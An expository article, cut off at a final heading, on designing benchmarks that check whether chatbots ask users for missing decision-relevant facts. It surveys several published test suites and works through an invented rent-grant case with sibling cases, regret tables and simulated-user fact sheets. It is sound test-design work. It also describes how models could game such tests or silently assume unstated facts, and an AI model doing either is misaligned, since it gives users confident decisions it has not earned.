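# Testing whether chatbots ask for the facts they need when users reveal them gradually

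## What the test measures and who takes part in it

People ask chatbots questions that call for a decision, such as "What is wrong with me?", "Do I qualify?" or "Which plan should we follow?", and they often leave out facts that the right decision depends on. Getting those facts by asking the user is called elicitation. An elicitation test checks whether a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, finds out the missing facts before it decides. Each test case has a decision to reach, an opening message, and a set of facts that the user knows. Any of these facts that the opening message leaves out is called a hidden fact.

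*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot that asks before it answers. A 35-year-old user says that one arm hurts and asks for the most likely cause. The chatbot asks where the pain is worst, and the user says the hand. It then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no) and whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends (yes). It names trigger finger, a condition in which a finger's tendon catches as it moves. A chatbot that answered at once might have said that this was probably tennis elbow and recommended rest. That would be right for many sore arms, but it is a poor guess when the pain is worst in the hand. The location of the pain is a deciding fact, meaning a hidden fact that can change the right decision, alone or together with others.

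### Four abilities

To get from the sore arm to trigger finger, the chatbot had to notice that the opening message did not contain enough information, choose useful questions, stop once it knew enough, and make a diagnosis from the replies. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) reports an older breakdown by Zhang and Choi that has only three stages: detecting that a question is needed, choosing it, and responding to the new information. Those stages are enough for the problems in *QuestBench*, because each can be solved after one question. When a decision depends on several facts, the model also has to judge after every reply whether to ask another question.

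The model should stop asking questions when it has sufficient information, meaning that the known facts leave only one right decision possible. Formally, $\Omega$ is the set of complete descriptions of the case that fit everything known so far, and $Y(\omega)$ is the right decision under the description $\omega$. The model has sufficient information when $Y(\omega_1) = Y(\omega_2)$ for every pair of descriptions in $\Omega$. The number of questions this takes can depend on the replies. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a guesser knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the guesser asks whether it has gills and the answer is yes, it is the shark and no more questions are needed. If it is the turtle, the guesser must also ask about eggs and feathers to rule out the dolphin and the penguin. A model that always asks three questions has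 not learned when to stop, because one question can be enough to identify the shark.

Choosing what to ask is the easiest ability for a model to fake, because a model that asks about everything will also ask about the facts that determine the right decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) guard against this in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks, by using control facts, which are hidden facts that sound relevant but cannot change the right decision. In one task, a dispatcher wants a plan for the morning's rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's return time of 10:40 sounds just as important, but it is a control fact and does not affect the plan. A model that reasons about its plan should find out vehicle 1's return time more often than vehicle 2's.

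Marking only the final decision is not enough, because a model can often guess it. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, the multiple-choice questions of MediQ, a set of medical cases, with only part of each patient's story and no chance to ask anything. It still picked the right option 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% with the whole story, so most of its score did not depend on asking questions. A model can also have the answers it needs and still decide wrongly. When the same researchers gave several models an identical, finished exchange of questions and answers, some identified the target and others did not. The models that failed did so because of how they used the answers, and better questions would not have helped them.

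### Missing information and ambiguity

The message about the sore arm was clear but lacked a fact. Li and colleagues make the same point with an arithmetic problem that asks how many eggs Janet has now if she had some and ate one. The question is easy to understand, but it can't be answered because the equation is $y = x_0 - 1$ and $x_0$ is not given.

Ambiguity is different from missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, give the example "help me work on this text", where "work on" could mean translate or summarise. Li and colleagues explain the difference using two steps, turning the words into a problem and then solving it. A request is ambiguous when its words fit more than one problem, and it is missing information when the problem is clear but nobody could solve it with the facts given.

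In a test of whether models ask questions, missing facts are a harder problem than ambiguous requests. A model can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its wording, but, as Huang and colleagues point out, nothing in a request shows that a fact is missing. The model can silently assume a value that nobody gave, build the rest of the conversation on it, and answer confidently, revealing the assumption only at the very end or never. Users are little help because they rarely know what the model lacks. Models don't often ask, either. In the sample of real queries that Zhang and colleagues examined, models responded with a question to fewer than 11% of the incomplete ones.

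Ambiguity and missing facts can overlap. Zhang and colleagues make some of their test requests ambiguous by weakening or deleting the verb that said what the user wanted, so the ambiguity comes from a missing word. Building cases around missing facts is still more practical. Sensible people may disagree about what an ambiguous request most likely means, and then no question is the right one. If a tester has a written list of hidden facts and a decision that depends on some of them, they can check whether the model obtained a fact and whether that fact mattered to the decision.

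### Who takes part, and what each one knows

The format depends on keeping knowledge apart. Four parties take part, though not every published test has all of them.

| Party | What it knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | The opening message and any records that come with the case | Asks questions, then decides |
| Simulated user | The opening message and the hidden facts | Plays the person seeking help |
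| Grader | All the facts, or the right decision that follows from them | Marks the final decision right or wrong |
| Expert reviewer | The case, the whole transcript and the standards of the profession | Judges how the model conducted the conversation |

In Ask2Decide, for instance, the model receives the dispatcher's short request and the company's records, which list vehicle 1 as due back at 11:40. The simulated user has a handful of one-sentence notes about today, including one about vehicle 1's return at 10:00. The grader checks each plan against the records with every note applied. Tang and colleagues never show the model the grader's result. The user can reject a plan, and the model may then revise it up to twice, but the plan made before any rejection is scored separately. A model can infer from a rejection that something is wrong today and improve its plan without having asked anything.

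The simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play a part. Huang and colleagues instead use an ordinary algorithm for their logic, mathematics and gene-regulation problems. It looks up the value of whichever variable the tested model asks about. They need a language model only where the questions are in free text, as in medicine.

Expert reviewers are professionals in the field of the case, and they assess what a grader misses. In CRAFT-MD, a test of medical conversation that Harvard Medical School described in January 2025, one AI program plays the patient and another marks the final diagnosis. Human experts then review each encounter, including how well the model gathered the relevant information. A doctor who reads the transcript should fault a model that skips half the history, even if it names the right disease and the program marks its diagnosis correct.

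### When the simulated user gives up a fact

Whether the model has to ask for facts, as assumed so far, depends on one rule in the simulated user's instructions. Under disclosure on request, the simulated user gives a hidden fact only when the model asks for it. Under scheduled disclosure, it gives the next fact at each turn, whatever the model asks.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) describes the best-known test that reveals facts on a schedule. It splits complete tasks into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. The simulated user starts by asking only how long Jay needs, then reveals at most one more piece per turn. A model that has been told the rate and the target but not the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five, since eight snowballs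 melt every hour. But a model loses nothing by not asking about melting, because the simulated user always supplies enough information in the end.

Such a test reveals whether a model holds back from answering early and whether it can repair a wrong start. Both are worth knowing. It cannot reveal whether the model would have found out about the melting by asking. Huang and colleagues compare eight benchmarks, their own included, and Laban and Hayashi's is the only one that they mark as not requiring the model to ask. (The schedule is a loose one. The simulated user picks whichever piece fits the conversation best, so a good question can bring a fact forward. It does not decide whether the fact arrives at all.)

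Having the user reveal facts only on request closes this loophole. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, the user asks the assistant to pay back a friend for last night's show tickets. The simulated user knows the friend's name and the amount, $85, but is told to give only the information the assistant explicitly asks for, so the assistant has to ask about both. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule and also have irrelevant or repeated questions met with a reply that contains no information.

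A model could still get around the test by asking "any other constraints?" and collecting the whole list. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues have their simulated user answer only questions about a specific object, and ask the model to narrow down any question that covers more than three objects. This is stricter than a real conversation, where a doctor or dispatcher can reasonably ask "Is there anything else I should know?" and will often hear something useful. The strict rule is probably still better for measuring whether a model can tell what it needs, but a model that scores badly under it might do somewhat better with a talkative user.

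### Actors as patients, and the librarian's desk

Medical schools have tested students in much this way for half a century. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move through a series of short stations, and at some of them an actor plays the patient. The actors train to present an illness in a standard way, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering the German-speaking countries, and an examiner assesses the student using a checklist or rating scale. One early brief for an actor was in effect a list of hidden facts about a 23-year-old nurse who had had asthma since childhood and was still breathless after an injection from her own doctor.

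The OSCE was meant to make clinical examinations fairer. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recalls the complaint about the "luck of the draw" in older examinations, where a student's result could depend on which patient was in the bed. Gleeson, who coined the name, credits a preliminary report that Ronald Harden and colleagues published in 1975, along with the "steeplechase", an older laboratory examination in which every student moved past the same microscopes. The first OSCE took place in Dundee in June 1977, and the name first appeared in print in 1979. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (2024) applied the idea to AI by proposing "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations".

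Reference librarians are closer to the chatbot's position than students in an OSCE, who know there is a history to take, because library visitors arrive with requests that sound complete. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor drew on long taped interviews with special librarians and information specialists, and called it a truism that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". One inquirer asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. Taylor proposed that a need passes through four levels: a vague dissatisfaction, a description in the person's own mind, a formal statement, and finally the "compromised" question, which the person has recast to suit what the library's files seem able to provide. The librarian has to work backwards from that question to the need. Most of those interviewed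 thought it critical to ask why the person wanted the information, because people who cannot define what they want can often still say what it is for.

Taylor's visitor is harder to help than a simulated user, because the visitor may not have put the need into words even in private. A simulated user already has every hidden fact and reveals each one when asked the right question, so tests with a fixed list of facts cover the easier part of the librarian's job.

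### Questions that serve an institution

Judges, journalists and oral historians, unlike doctors and librarians, mostly ask questions for reasons other than helping the person they are questioning. De Lima and Yang (2026) study this kind of questioning in *YIELD*. They define an information elicitation agent as one that questions people in support of an institution's aims, and they have collected 2,281 real dialogues between people for training such agents: 1,383 oral histories, 621 judicial dialogues, 148 academic interviews and 129 journalistic ones. They also warn of the risks of leading questions, unequal power and careless handling of private information, which are graver when the answers serve someone other than the person giving them.

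Elicitation in oral history has a different standard of success. A user who wants a decision is best served by the few questions that settle it. An oral history has no decision to settle, and De Lima and Yang stress that many different questions may be worth asking at any point. In training, their reward counts the people, places and other named things that appear for the first time in the respondent's reply, so questions that draw out more of them score higher. It is also hard to say which questioner did well when no particular facts decide the outcome. Crowd workers rated questions on a five-point scale for how far they moved the conversation forward, and models working from a prompt alone averaged 4.25, compared with 3.89 for the real interviewers. De Lima and Yang suspect that the raters were rewarding fuller sentences.

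In their experiments, the model reads five turns of an existing transcript and writes the interviewer's next line. No respondent answers it, so the experiments also don't include an actual conversation.

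## Writing cases and working out which facts decide them

Each case needs a decision that someone can mark right or wrong. "Do I qualify?" works wherever written rules fix who qualifies, but "Which flat should I rent?" doesn't, because two sensible advisers could recommend different flats. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces BeNYfits, a benchmark of decisions about public benefits, and notes that eligibility for tax credits, scholarships, business incentives and social services is a yes-or-no decision. The tested model reads the requirements, questions the user and gives its verdict in as few turns as it can. In a simplified version of one scheme, Train & Earn, applicants must be out of work, and eligible men must have registered for selective service (the US draft register). Every applicant must also be a homeless or runaway youth, be or have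 been in foster care, or live in a household that gets food assistance.

Besides written rules, clinical procedures and optimisation problems can also supply checkable answers. Huang and colleagues took 59 diagnostic procedures from clinical textbooks and guidelines, drew each one as a decision tree, and hid the last one to four findings on a path through it. Tang and colleagues started from optimisation problems, for which a solver can compute the best plan. In both cases, the source of the answer exists before anyone writes the user's part, and the tester can work backwards from that source to list the facts that decide the answer.

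### The rent grant

In an invented case, a tenant writes, "I rent my flat. Can I get the rent grant?" Tenants get the grant if their monthly income is under 1,500 and they either have lived in the flat for at least 12 months or have a dependent child. The message leaves out five facts that the tenant knows. Income, length of residence and whether the tenant has a dependent child are deciding facts. Whether the tenant has a car and how much they have in savings are control facts, because neither affects eligibility.

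The model under test receives the invented rule along with the opening message, because it can't have learned the rule in training. Hiding a real rule would also test whether the model knows the subject. In their clinical cases, Huang and colleagues show the model the possible recommendations and a list of permitted questions, but not the decision tree, so a model that is good at finding out what it needs can still fail because it doesn't know the medicine. If a model has the rule and still asks the tenant about savings, it is probably asking out of habit, since many real benefits have a savings limit. Savings is therefore a better control fact than, say, the tenant's favourite colour.

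The hidden facts should be plain statements such as "I earn 1,350 a month". If the simulated user replied "my income is low enough", it would be making a judgment that the model is supposed to make.

### Facts as variables

The method for deciding which facts count comes from *QuestBench*, where Li and colleagues treat an incomplete request as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target variable to work out. In the rent grant, let $L$ mean that income is under 1,500, $R$ that the tenant has lived there for at least 12 months, and $K$ that there is a dependent child. The target $Y$ is whether the tenant qualifies, and the constraint is

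$$Y = L \land (R \lor K).$$

The opening message reveals none of the three values, which leaves eight feasible states, or complete descriptions that fit what is known, and the tenant qualifies in three of them. (The car and the savings would multiply the number of states without changing any answer.) A set of unknown variables $S$ is sufficient if learning their values always fixes the target, whatever those values turn out to be. With $\Omega$ again as the set of feasible states, any two states that agree on $S$ also agree on the answer:

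$$\omega_1|_S = \omega_2|_S \;\Rightarrow\; Y(\omega_1) = Y(\omega_2) \quad \text{for all } \omega_1, \omega_2 \in \Omega.$$

The size of the smallest sufficient set, $k$, measures how much is missing. Li and colleagues use only problems with $k = 1$. Huang and colleagues extend the method to several missing facts, with $k$ up to 4, in a test suite called MT-InfoSeek.

For the rent grant, $k = 3$, because no two facts chosen in advance are enough to decide every tenant's case. If the income is unknown, the answer stays open for anyone with a child. If the residence is unknown, the answer stays open for a low earner with no child, and if it is unknown whether the tenant has a child, the answer stays open for a low earner who moved in recently.

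Many tenants need fewer than three questions, since a high income settles the matter at once. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, and the model asks about income first, then residence, then the child, stopping as soon as it can. Half of the tenants then need one question, a quarter need two and a quarter need three, for an average of 1.75. Starting with residence raises the average to 2.25. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definitions. Their $k$ describes the worst case for an opening, and a second, often smaller, number describes how many facts it takes to pin down one particular answer, such as the shark that a single question about gills identifies. For the rent grant it makes more sense to count tenant by tenant, because the same "no" can go to a tenant who earns too much or to one who has neither the residence nor a child.

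#### What QuestBench found with one missing fact

*QuestBench* contains logic puzzles about the character of an imaginary Alice, block-stacking planning problems in which the starting position is partly unknown, and school arithmetic with a number missing, posed both in words and as equations. The model picks its question from a list that also includes "No questions needed". Li and colleagues tested leading models between June 2024 and March 2025. The best scores were 50% on logic, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and 47% on planning, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On arithmetic, the best models scored above 90%, partly because the lists were shorter, with 3.5 options on average compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning.

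The models could often solve a logic puzzle once given the missing fact, even when they had failed to identify that fact themselves. When the researchers kept only the puzzles that a model answered correctly with the fact restored, its score for choosing the right question hardly changed. On planning problems, the same filter usually raised scores by several points, so some of the difficulty there was in the planning itself. The models also seldom admitted being stuck. In a separate run on planning problems, 42% of which lacked a fact, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "not sure" 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.7% of the time, respectively.

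All of these models are long out of date, and the arithmetic, at least, is no longer a useful test. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models reliably solved the equation problems even with several numbers hidden, so they had to write harder ones, with longer chains of dependent quantities and side calculations that don't affect the target.

*QuestBench* is also limited to problems with one missing fact. Li and colleagues argue that a problem with $k$ missing facts becomes a one-fact problem after $k-1$ good questions, so a model's accuracy on one-fact problems is a ceiling on its accuracy on problems with more. That seems right, but a model may stop asking before it reaches the one-fact problem. In the rent grant, once a tenant has reported a low income and a short residence, the only missing fact is about a child. A model that could finish from there may have stopped after hearing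 about the income.

#### Checking that the facts really decide the case

To build their logic puzzles, Li and colleagues look for two sets of facts that differ in only one fact and lead to opposite answers, then delete that fact. This method works when one fact is missing but fails when several are. If two tenants differ only in income and get opposite answers, that proves income matters, but other facts may also be needed to decide the case.

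For their arithmetic problems with several missing numbers, Huang and colleagues therefore make three checks on every set of facts they hide:

1. The visible information must leave the answer open.
2. The visible information and the whole hidden set together must settle it.
3. No smaller part of the hidden set may settle it.

Impossible combinations of facts can make these checks misleading. Suppose the council registered a child as dependent only after the family had lived in the flat for 12 months. Nobody could then have a registered child and a short residence, so every low earner with a child would already qualify through residence. The child would be a control fact even though the rule still mentions it, and $k$ would drop to 2. Huang and colleagues guard against this in their logic puzzles by listing every combination of hidden values and discarding the impossible ones. For each fact,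 they then look for two remaining combinations that differ only in that fact and give different answers. A writer can do the same for the rent grant by hand, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the list, so a case with ten needs a program.

### Guessing, and sibling cases

A well-built case can still be easy to guess. If each of the three conditions holds half the time, independently, a model that says no to every tenant without asking anything is right in five of eight cases, or 62.5%. A model that asks only about income, turns down the high earners and tells everyone else that they qualify is right in seven of eight, but it has decided four of the eight cases without enough information.

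Medical cases made from exam questions have the same weakness. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) took multiple-choice questions that each came with a patient record, kept only the patient's age, sex and main complaint in the opening, and gave the full record to a simulated patient. It also tested models without any conversation. GPT-3.5 chose the right option 55.8% of the time with the whole record, 45.6% with the opening alone, and 36.7% with only the question and the options.

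Newer models guess better. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only the opening of these cases, it scored 60 to 70%, and luck accounts for little of that. Depending on the question set, the model picked the right option in at least two of four attempts on 61% to 74% of the questions. Random picks among four options would do so on about 26%. The model presumably knows the usual diagnosis for a patient of that age with that complaint, and exam writers favor typical patients.

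Guessing can even make asking look harmful. When Li, Balachandran and colleagues let models choose at each turn between asking and answering, the models asked nothing in most cases. Their accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer immediately from the opening. In a more elaborate procedure, the model wrote out its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale before each turn, and the researchers combined three such ratings. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy 22.3% above the basic version's and closed about half of the gap between answering from the opening and answering from the full record. The models are old, but the measure still has the same problem, because when guessing scores well, good questions have little room to improve the score.

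The remedy is to write sibling cases, which share an opening message but have different right answers. For the rent grant, four sibling cases are enough, each about a different tenant.

| Tenant | Monthly income | Time in the flat | Dependent child | Gets the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,350 | 20 months | No | Yes |
| B | 1,900 | 20 months | No | No |
| C | 1,350 | 5 months | Yes | Yes |
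| D | 1,350 | 5 months | No | No |

All four tenants send the same message. A and B differ only in income, A and D only in residence, and C and D only in the child, so each deciding fact changes the correct answer within one pair. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets two right, but it scores zero if the tester passes the family only when all four decisions are right. The model that asks only about income also scores zero under that rule, because it tells tenant D to expect a grant. Someone who tossed a coin for each tenant would pass one time in sixteen.

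Huang and colleagues test models on the full set of siblings for each problem. Each of their 600 logic problems becomes two cases, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, for a total of 1,200. Their 370 clinical openings become 1,595 cases. Their arithmetic problems have only one case each, but this is less of a worry because a number is harder to guess than a yes or a no.

Two further variants take little work to add. One is a copy of tenant A without a car. The right decision stays the same, so a model that changes its decision has used a fact it should have ignored. The other has a fuller opening: "I rent my flat and earn 2,400 a month. Can I get the rent grant?" The model should say no without asking any questions. The planning problems in *QuestBench* include cases of this kind, for which "No questions needed" is the correct choice. Without such cases, the test would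 not penalize a model that always asks about income first.

### What a fact is worth

The formulation so far separates facts that can change the decision from those that can't. It treats a fact that saves a few minutes' driving the same as one without which the whole plan fails. Ask2Decide, by Tang and colleagues, quantifies this difference.

The hidden facts in its tasks correct or complete the records. They are of five kinds: unwritten standing rules, sudden accidents, news that arrived after the records were made, system updates that haven't reached the records, and plain mistakes. For example, "One truck broke down this morning" is an accident, and a nurse's lapsed certificate that the files still show as valid is a mistake. The researchers can score any plan using a complete mathematical model of the task, which the tested agent never sees. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss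 of 1. A workable plan that does 20% worse than the best one has a loss of 0.2, and no plan's loss can exceed 1.

To value a hidden fact $h$, they imagine an agent that already knows some other hidden facts $S$ but doesn't know whether $h$ holds. It faces one of two problems: $\theta_S$, the records corrected by the facts in $S$ only, or $\theta_{S \cup \{h\}}$, the same with $h$ added. It has to commit to a single plan $x$ for both. With $\ell$ as the loss, the regret of not knowing $h$ is

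$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x} \max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\; \ell(x;\theta_{S \cup \{h\}})\}.$$

The inner maximum is a plan's regret in whichever of the two problems it does worse, and the outer minimum selects the plan for which that regret is smallest. This is minimax regret, which Leonard Savage introduced into statistics in 1951. If one plan is best in both problems, the minimax regret is zero and the chatbot didn't need to ask.

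The value depends on what the agent already knows, so Tang and colleagues compute it at the two extremes. Standalone regret, $\Delta_h(\emptyset)$, is the value for an agent that knows only the records. Conditional regret, $\Delta_h(H \setminus \{h\})$, where $H$ is the set of all hidden facts, is the value for an agent that knows every hidden fact except $h$. The two can differ sharply, as they do in the task with the dispatcher and the two vehicles.

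| Hidden fact | Standalone regret | Conditional regret |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 (the records have 11:40) | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes (not in the records) | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has only the records can't guarantee a loss below 35% without asking about vehicle 1. Once the agent knows everything else, vehicle 1's return time barely matters, presumably because the other facts already force a similar plan. The ride limit, by contrast, makes no difference to the plan that fits the records, but not knowing it causes a 14% loss under the day's real conditions. An evaluator who computed only one of the two numbers would have judged one of these facts nearly worthless.

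Vehicle 2's return time is what Tang and colleagues call a twin: a control fact of the same form as a deciding fact, about a different object, with zero regret on both measures. Of the 235 hidden facts in Ask2Decide, 95 are twins. They change the records in much the same ways as the other hidden facts do, by altering a number, taking something out of use, adding a constraint or shifting the objective, so a model can't spot them by their type. (The models in their experiments found out deciding facts only slightly more often than twins.)

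Comparing the best results with and without a fact can't replace the formula, because a fact can change the best possible result without changing the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the best possible profit on the day is $2,800, but it would have been $3,250 at the old price of glucose syrup. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about the new price would not recover any of the $450 difference, and the conditional regret is zero. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and its conditional regret is 0.093.

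#### A fact can matter and still score zero

Tang and colleagues caution that a zero applies only to the background against which they checked it. Suppose, in the rent grant example, that the council's old file on a tenant shows an income of 1,900, five months' residence and no child. All three entries are out of date: the tenant now earns 1,350, has lived in the flat for 20 months and has a child. Residence has zero standalone regret, because the income on file rules out the grant anyway. It also has zero conditional regret, because the child is enough once the true income is known. The child has zero regret on both measures too, because 20 months' residence would also be enough. Yet a model that learns only the new income wrongly says no, because the file still shows five months' residence and no child, and it needs to learn one of those two facts to answer correctly.

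With three deciding facts, a tester can check every background and avoid the mistake. That is too much work in large planning tasks, where checking only the two extremes is a reasonable compromise. A few facts that look like controls in such a task may still not be, so a model shouldn't lose marks for asking about them.

#### Average losses in the rent grant

A tester can calculate minimax regret without probabilities, which helps when nobody knows how often trucks break down. But it doesn't account for how common a problem is. When the tester can assign probabilities and losses to a case's outcomes, the average loss is more informative.

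Suppose a tenant who qualifies but doesn't apply loses 300, and a tenant who applies without qualifying loses 20 in time and paperwork. Each condition again holds half the time. If the model asks nothing and advises everyone to apply, five tenants in eight lose 20, an average loss of $\tfrac{5}{8} \times 20 = 12.5$. If it advises everyone not to apply, three in eight lose 300, an average of 112.5. A model that asks nothing therefore does best by advising everyone to apply. Scoring by accuracy alone favors the opposite advice, which is right for 62.5% of tenants but leads to the larger average loss.

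Asking about income cuts the average loss to 2.5. The model tells high earners, who are half of the total, not to apply, and they lose nothing. Three in four low earners qualify, so the model advises all low earners to apply, and the quarter who don't qualify waste 20 each. The average loss is therefore 5 among low earners and 2.5 overall.

| What the model finds out | Best advice | Average loss |
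|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Apply | 12.5 |
| Residence only | Apply, whatever the reply | 12.5 |
| Income only | Apply if income is low | 2.5 |
| Income and residence | Apply if income is low | 2.5 |
| All three | Follow the rule | 0 |

Asking only about residence has no value because the answer doesn't change the advice. Half of the long-standing tenants and a quarter of the recent arrivals qualify, and both groups should apply because a tenant could lose 300 by not applying and only 20 by applying. The question's information gain in bits is still above zero, since the answer changes the probability that the tenant qualifies. Asking only about savings also has no value, but savings never affect the advice, while residence does once the model also asks about the child. A tester who valued questions one at a time would miss this difference.

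The last rows of the table show that it can be unclear when a model should stop asking questions. After learning that income is low, a model that looks one question ahead calculates no benefit from asking about residence and gives its advice. A model that looks two questions ahead calculates that asking about both residence and the child would save the tenant 5 on average. Whether that is worth two more questions depends on how much the tenant minds answering them, and "you may well qualify, so apply" is decent advice from a busy adviser. But by the standard of sufficient information, a model that gives this advice has stopped too early. Testers who want to apply that standard should ask for a verdict on whether the tenant qualifies and tell the model that the verdict has to be certain, so that they don't mark down a sensible choice to stop.

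### When all the facts still leave the decision open

Everything above assumes that a person who knew all the facts would know the right answer. The simplest check is to have several experts work separately on the complete case and write down their decision and the facts they relied on. If they disagree, the writer has to find out why.

Sometimes a fact is missing and each expert has assumed something different, so the writer can add that fact to the hidden ones. Sometimes the rule is unclear. A tenant who earns 1,600 before tax and 1,400 after it will get a yes from one adviser and a no from another, and asking the tenant more questions can't settle which is right. The writer can define income in the rule or keep incomes well away from the limit, as with tenants A to D. Sometimes experts simply disagree about what to do. Such a case has no single right answer, so it can't count towards accuracy,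 though expert reviewers might still learn something from how a model handles it.

For the arithmetic problems in *QuestBench*, Li and colleagues first had annotators solve each complete problem. They threw out every problem that an annotator found too ambiguous to solve or answered differently from the published solution. Three annotators then translated each remaining problem into variables and equations. These translations sometimes differed, and the researchers kept all the ones that produced the correct answer. Requiring agreement on the answer but allowing different accounts of the facts behind it seems right for other fields too, since two advisers can agree that a tenant qualifies and still break the reasons down differently.

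Medical cases are harder to check. Huang and colleagues proofread all of their decision trees against the textbook and the articles it cites, and a clinical expert reviewed ten of them. This is decent evidence that the trees match the book, but weaker evidence that practising doctors would all make the same decision. Throwing out disputed cases also leaves cases that are more clear-cut than real ones, so a model's score on them probably overstates its ability.

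Many existing questions don't contain enough detail to start from. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a language model to find questions whose meaning can't be determined without more context. The model classed between 16% and more than 60% of the questions in several widely used question-answering datasets this way. Li, Balachandran and colleagues knew of only two medical datasets with enough information about each patient to support a diagnosis. Most medical datasets test knowledge and don't describe a patient at length.

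Even those two lack some of the details that a conversation calls for. An exam writer includes what a reader needs to choose among four options, but a doctor or a good model will ask about other things, which the simulated patient can't answer. In *MediQ* the models often repeated such questions, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about two percentage points when the researchers removed the unanswerable exchanges from the conversation before it decided. The options also narrow the diagnosis. A rash that could be any of a dozen conditions may fit only one of the four listed, so a tester who drops the options and asks for a free-text diagnosis has to check again that the facts lead to one answer.

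A pilot run will find most of the gaps. The writer collects reasonable questions from models and experts that the case doesn't cover, such as whether the tenant shares the flat or already receives another benefit, and adds a reply to each. The writer then has to repeat the check on combinations, in case a new fact changes who gets the grant.

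## Building a simulated user who gives facts in small pieces

The language model that plays the tenant needs a private fact sheet, an opening message, a rule for releasing facts and a way of wording its replies. The tester also has to check each reply against the sheet. Zhang and colleagues describe all of this for VagueBench, their benchmark of everyday requests, in enough detail to copy.

### Cutting a complete request down

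VagueBench starts from real requests that are already complete, so the researchers know what they have hidden. Such requests are rare. Zhang and colleagues began with about 100,000 messages to a commercial AI assistant, from users who had agreed to share them. They removed 48.7% using simple rules on length and unsafe content. They then used language models to filter out 39.3% that were greetings, test strings or messages that made no sense without an earlier conversation, and another 6.1% that had too little detail to remove any. After a few annotation failures, 4,930 requests remained, about one in twenty.

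For each of these, the model GLM-5 lists the intents (what the user wants done) and the details (how to do it). It does this twice, independently, and GPT-5.4 settles any disagreement. The average request has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. A language model then writes two vaguer versions of each request. For example, the intent-vague version of "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" is "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", which weakens only the words that reveal what the user wants. The fully vague version, "Help me work on this article", also removes the details.

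On average, intent-vague requests contain 77.0% of the listed information and fully vague ones 18.7%. Intent-vague requests are mostly ambiguous, so the fully vague ones are the better pattern for a test about missing facts. Two graduate students judged 100 of the vague requests and thought nearly all called for a question. But they could see the complete requests, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food", one of the fully vague requests, might have just listed a few restaurants without asking anything.

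A tester can build the rent-grant opening the same way, by writing the tenant's complete message and then deleting facts from it. But VagueBench doesn't check whether a hidden detail would change the answer, and a restaurant recommendation has no single right answer. The tester still has to work out which facts decide the case.

### The fact sheet

The user behind "Palo Alto Japanese food" wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business meal, at around $120 a person and preferably with a private room. The VagueBench sheet has a separate entry for each of these details, with the topics that should trigger it and a short reply. The budget entry lists "budget", "price" and "spending", but the simulated user matches on meaning, so "roughly how much do you want to spend?" also triggers it.

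Tenant C from the rent-grant family, who has a low income, a short residence and a child, could have this sheet:

| Fact | Give it when the model asks about | Tenant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Pay, earnings, monthly income | "I earn 1,350 a month." |
| Residence | Time in the flat, moving-in date | "I moved in five months ago." |
| Child | Children, dependants, who lives there | "I have a dependent child. She's six." |
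| Car | Car, vehicle | "I have an old car." |
| Savings | Savings, money in the bank | "I have about 4,000 saved." |

The sheet leaves out the grant rule, the right decision and the labels "deciding" and "control". A real tenant wouldn't know them, and a model that did might steer the conversation towards the child. It is risky to give the model this information and tell it to play ignorant. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), a model was told to answer surveys as people who knew nothing about the item in question. It still rated favourable real items above their matched counterparts, which it should not have done if it had ignored what it knew. The paper suggests that a similar leak could make a simulated user unnaturally cooperative when the model playing it has the correct solution.

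### What releases a fact

The VagueBench user follows five rules:

1. It gives a fact when a question matches that fact in meaning.
2. It answers a question that matches nothing with a random deflection from a short list, such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
3. It volunteers nothing.
4. If the model asks for the same fact again, it replies "I mentioned that earlier" or repeats the value, and the model gets no new credit.
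5. If one message matches several facts, it gives them all.

Without the fourth rule, a model could raise its score by asking about the budget three times.

Under similar rules, tenant C might give these three replies. If the model asks "What do you earn, and how long have you lived there?", the tenant says, "I earn 1,350 a month, and I moved in five months ago." If it asks about savings, the tenant says, "I have about 4,000 saved," although savings don't affect the grant. If it asks "Is there anything else I should know?", the tenant says "Like what?", which is the hardest of the three replies to defend.

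### "Anything else I should know?"

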